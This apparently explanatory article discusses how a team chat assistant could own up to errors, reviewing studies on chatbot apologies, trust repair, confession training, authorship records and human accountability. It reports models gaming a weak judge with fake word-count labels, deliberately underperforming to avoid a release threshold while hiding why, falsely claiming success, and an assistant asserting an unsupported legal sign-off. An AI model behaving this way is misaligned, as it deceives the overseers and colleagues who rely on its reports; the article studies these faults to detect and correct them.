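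In a trial with 30 people, 64% said that GroupGPT joined in at the right moments. Neither this figure nor the timing score measures whether its factual corrections were accurate. The small model also processes only the 20 most recent messages. If Maya moved the launch 60 messages ago and someone now mentions 3 June, the model's input doesn't show that the date has changed, so it has no basis for intervening.

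An AI assistant that speaks less can make a group discussion more comfortable. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a model analyzed recorded group conversations and wrote rules for when an assistant should speak and what it should say. In 462 new conversations, an assistant following these rules took 24.7% fewer turns than assistants with expert-written instructions for each task. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and group productivity did not fall. The comparison groups came from an earlier stage of the project, so differences between participants may explain some of the improvement.

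Companies that run group chats may prefer an assistant that gets people to post more. *GCAgent* (Meng, Xie et al., 2026) reports that adding assistants to groups on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu increased the number of messages by 28.80% in a live comparison. This figure measures activity rather than accuracy, and a wrong answer can also increase messages because people have to sort it out. The setting was also very different from a workplace. Users summoned the assistants by name, and 97% of the more than one million assistants they created were for companionship and entertainment.

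## Can an assistant be made to own up to its errors?

When Aisha says that the launch date is wrong, the assistant should name its wrong statement, give the right one, correct anything that relied on the error, and leave a record of the change. In the launch channel, a good reply would say that the assistant told Luis the launch was on 3 June, that Maya had moved it to 10 June, and that the old date had also affected other posts. It would link to Maya's message so that anyone can check the correction.

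Finding those other posts is the hard part. Suppose the assistant has also posted a deadline for Aisha's press release, which has to go out a week before the launch. It counted back from 3 June and gave 27 May, so a search for "3 June" would miss the mistake. With the launch on 10 June, the right deadline is 3 June. If Aisha has already corrected it by hand, replacing every "3 June" in the channel with "10 June" would make it wrong again. The harness therefore needs a record of which statements were based on the launch date. Even then, if Luis has emailed customers the old date, the assistant can only suggest that he write to them again.

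The assistant's answer also said that legal had signed off. Aisha didn't object to that, so an assistant that corrects only what people complain about would leave that claim in place. After one error, it makes sense to recheck the whole answer against the thread.

None of these steps requires an apology, but much of the research on how chatbots should handle their mistakes is about apologies and trust.

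### Which apologies do people like?

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people scripted chats in which a user called Alice pointed out a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had overlooked a time zone in a restaurant booking, suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, or invented a research reference. It then apologised and corrected the mistake.

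The researchers wrote three apologies for each mistake. The rote one was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one described how the mistake might have affected Alice. Participants saw the apologies two at a time and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
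| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over both others |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of those who chose the explanatory apology said they liked having an explanation. Some who rejected it saw it as an excuse or an attempt to shift blame, particularly when the chatbot attributed its bias to its training data. Some people preferred the rote apology, mostly because it was short.

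These preferences don't show which apology leads to a better correction, because the same correction follows all three apologies, it always works, and Alice always thanks the chatbot. The chatbot fails to correct itself in only one chat, which the researchers used to check whether participants were paying attention. In the chat about the invented reference, Alice accepts the replacement because it "sounds right", even though the first reference was fake. The researchers had supplied a real paper as the replacement, but a real chatbot might have invented another reference.

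The explanatory apology also makes a claim about what caused the error, and the conversations Erdal analysed show that chatbots can invent such causes. This kind of apology is the most popular, but it also leaves the most room for a second false statement. An explanation is safer if the harness can support it, for example with a record of which messages the model received.

### Does a correction restore trust?

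Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured whether people stopped believing a chatbot's error after it was corrected, and what they thought of the chatbot. Their 120 participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about food or sleep, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. They later received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. The table shows average results on seven-point scales.

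| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief were small enough to be due to chance, but Drew's ratings were clearly higher when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because every participant saw an error and rated Drew only at the end. All three groups may have lost trust in Drew, and the group that saw it correct itself may have lost less.

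For a team, the more useful result is that belief in the error fell equally whether the assistant or someone else corrected it. If Aisha posts the right date, Luis will probably believe her as readily as he would believe a correction from the assistant. He may then trust the assistant less, which is reasonable when a colleague had to catch its mistake.

Admitting errors early may also help. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. People trusted the assistant more when it communicated its mistakes than when it did nothing to repair trust, and early repair tended to work better. In a channel, an early correction also reaches people before they act on the wrong date.

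Evidence on blame is mixed. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a 2022 online study of 37 people, found that participants thought better of AI agents that accepted blame than of agents that shifted it to others. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with a navigating robot in which blaming external factors repaired trust best. This is a good reason not to use trust as the main measure of success, since a company that designs for trust could end up with an assistant that blames others for its errors.

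*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that didn't respond to its failure. A team assistant's promise is empty unless the harness changes something, because the model doesn't learn from the exchange. Pareek et al. (2024) proposed repairing trust with a message that the underlying model has been upgraded, but a company could send that message without upgrading anything.

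### Rewarding a model for reporting its faults

If a model's answers earn higher scores when they look successful, training can discourage it from mentioning their faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report those faults separately. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore be rewarded for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

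The model could also try to deceive the judge that scores the confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might still earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one only has to point to the cheating, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward than false ones.

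OpenAI tested this idea with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the judge increasingly accepted the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all its failures.

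The argument works less well when an assistant falsely claims to have behaved well. A judge can quickly confirm an admission that points to a particular fault, but it has to search the whole answer to confirm that there was no fault. The confession may then be as hard to judge as the answer was.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke cheating, hallucination and other faults. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of answers, for example, it would have failed to report 22% of those violations (4.4 ÷ 20).

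Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. The method could therefore miss the launch date error, since if Maya's message about 10 June never reached the model, even an honest confession would state that 3 June matched the thread. The method has a better chance of catching the false claim about legal sign-off, because the model could report that nothing in its input supported it. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, and the false claim would already be in the channel unless the product requested the confession before posting the answer.

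In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, an improved version of the training made the model more likely to state plainly, when it had misbehaved, that it had failed an instruction. Before, it had often said that it was unsure. Results got worse on one test, which checked for deliberately poor performance. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a threshold that would block its release.

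Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a separate model that looks for signs of particular behaviour. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the confessing model's written reasoning, although many of these tests concerned hidden influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing. They note that a model might answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but miss those nobody thought to ask about.

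*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a related method. It puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the model. The add-on is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't make ordinary answers worse. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to admit to hidden goals.

### Confessing too much or too little

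For its confessions to be useful, an assistant must also avoid admitting faults that didn't occur. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so once each. The researchers counted these as false confessions because nobody had trained the models to invent citations. But models do invent citations without such training, so some of Llama's confessions may have accurately described its general behaviour.

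Models without special training can also understate their faults. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said they would do in a described situation with what they did, and found almost no correlation (0.04). The models also understated their harmful behaviour. So asking an assistant in advance whether it tends to blame users is unlikely to tell a team much.

A model that reports its failures well may stop doing so after further training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had already learned to report failed attempts. They trained it 20 separate times to combine four numbers into a target number, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

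Tiny differences in training could produce this spread. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects nothing but rounding, and the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. The model had learned to begin its report after a paragraph break, and inserting that break after a failed attempt made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make them any more consistent.

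Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model during training when it drifted from its original behaviour on failed puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 28 percentage points to 9, and false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%. The smaller model also became more consistent, but solved fewer puzzles. Rewarding admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still produces some, since training can't reward a response that never appears.

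The main results come from puzzles and small models, and smaller tests with two other model families did not show such a large spread. The main results are still a reason for a team to repeat its checks when a vendor updates the assistant, even if the new version scores the same on accuracy. A team could keep a few old threads, object to some of the assistant's right answers and some of its wrong ones, and see whether it corrects only the wrong ones.

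### Records of who wrote what

A good record lets a team settle a dispute without relying on the assistant's account of what it did. The table applies three common kinds of record to the launch channel.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a note to a message | Maya wrote the message behind "3 June" | Whether she later changed the date |
| Edit history | Who changed the note to 10 June, and when | Whether the new date is right |
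| Label on AI-written text | Software wrote "legal has signed off" | Whether anybody checked it |

Together, they would show that Aisha never gave the assistant a date. They would not have stopped the assistant from claiming that she had, but anyone in the channel could have refuted the claim in a few seconds.

When the assistant has posted something wrong, it could mark the post as wrong, link it to the correction and notify the people who had asked. If it only edits the post without telling anyone, Luis may never learn that the date he read has changed. If it only adds a correction further down, someone who finds the old post through a search may miss it.

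Records can name the wrong author, as Facilitator's meeting notes did when they credited a participant. Suppose the software wrongly writes that legal has signed off, and the notes name Maya as their author. If she corrects the line, the edit history will suggest that she fixed her own mistake. Microsoft's description of the problem is undated, so the company may have fixed it by December 2026. A team can find out by running a short test meeting and checking whose name appears on the notes.

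Software projects offer a better model. Empirical's *Guidelines for AI-Assisted Development*, written for a code library project, allow contributors to credit an AI tool with a change, but the description of the change must also include the username of the person responsible for it. Later readers can see which tool wrote the code and who is responsible for it. Meeting notes could do the same by listing Facilitator as the author and Maya as the reviewer, but only if she had reviewed them.

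Researchers have tested parts of this approach. Links to sources helped individual readers judge answers, and SpeakerMem-R1's linked records helped one of two models answer questions about simulated chats. Those experiments didn't measure whether a group with better records blames the right person or corrects its errors sooner.

### Who answers for the assistant?

An assistant can't bear responsibility for its errors, even if it writes that it takes full responsibility. *Beyond bullshit*, by three of the philosophers who worked on the apology experiment, argues that chatbots merely echo human apologies and are not the kind of agent that can apologize. Many participants in that experiment held a similar view. When asked to explain how far chatbots are responsible for what they do, about 39% described them as mere code, and 31% pointed to the people who build and use them.

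*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to divide the work among people. Its 24 guidelines draw on a workshop with 15 experts and 481 recommendations collected from 93 papers. Some would help directly with errors, such as disclosing where a language model was involved, providing data sources and signs of uncertainty, and auditing teams periodically.

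None of the 24 headline rules requires each assistant to have one named person responsible for it. The case for naming someone comes from the way each guideline is addressed to the assistant, the person using it, the team's designer or the wider organisation. The workshop experts asked for this because earlier guidelines concentrated on the AI and included little about what people should do. Naming Maya would apply the same idea to the launch channel, so that at least one person knows checking the assistant's notes is her job.

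Yurrita and colleagues tested the guidelines by asking ten other experts how they would use them to prevent a described failure. The experts found them more relevant to coding and legal work than to a travel assistant for consumers. One doubted that a database of failures would work in practice, because "people tend to write really bad documentation". The guidelines have not yet been tested in real workplaces.

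A named person may also be unable to check everything. Empirical requires the responsible person to review and fully understand all the code, which is possible because changes arrive in separate batches that can wait for approval. A team assistant posts all day. If it posts 40 messages a day and each takes two minutes to check, Maya would spend 80 minutes a day checking them. She would probably start skimming, and the team would then have someone to blame but would not catch many more errors.

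A smaller duty would be fairer. Suppose five of the 40 messages concern dates, approvals or promises to customers. Maya could check those five, plus five of the other 35 chosen at random, in 20 minutes. She would miss most errors in those 35, so the team would have to agree that she is responsible for doing these checks and fixing what she finds, not for every sentence the assistant writes. The vendor would remain responsible for faults in the harness, since she can't see or repair them.

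Microsoft's Channel Agent already supports a narrow version of this, because a team can appoint people to approve the agent's status reports before they appear in the channel. The agent's ordinary answers don't need approval, so this feature would not have stopped the reply to Luis. Approvers may also overlook errors, since the managers in the BCG experiment missed many even when reviewing was their only task. Neither Microsoft nor Yurrita and colleagues report whether teams with a named reviewer let fewer errors through than teams without one.
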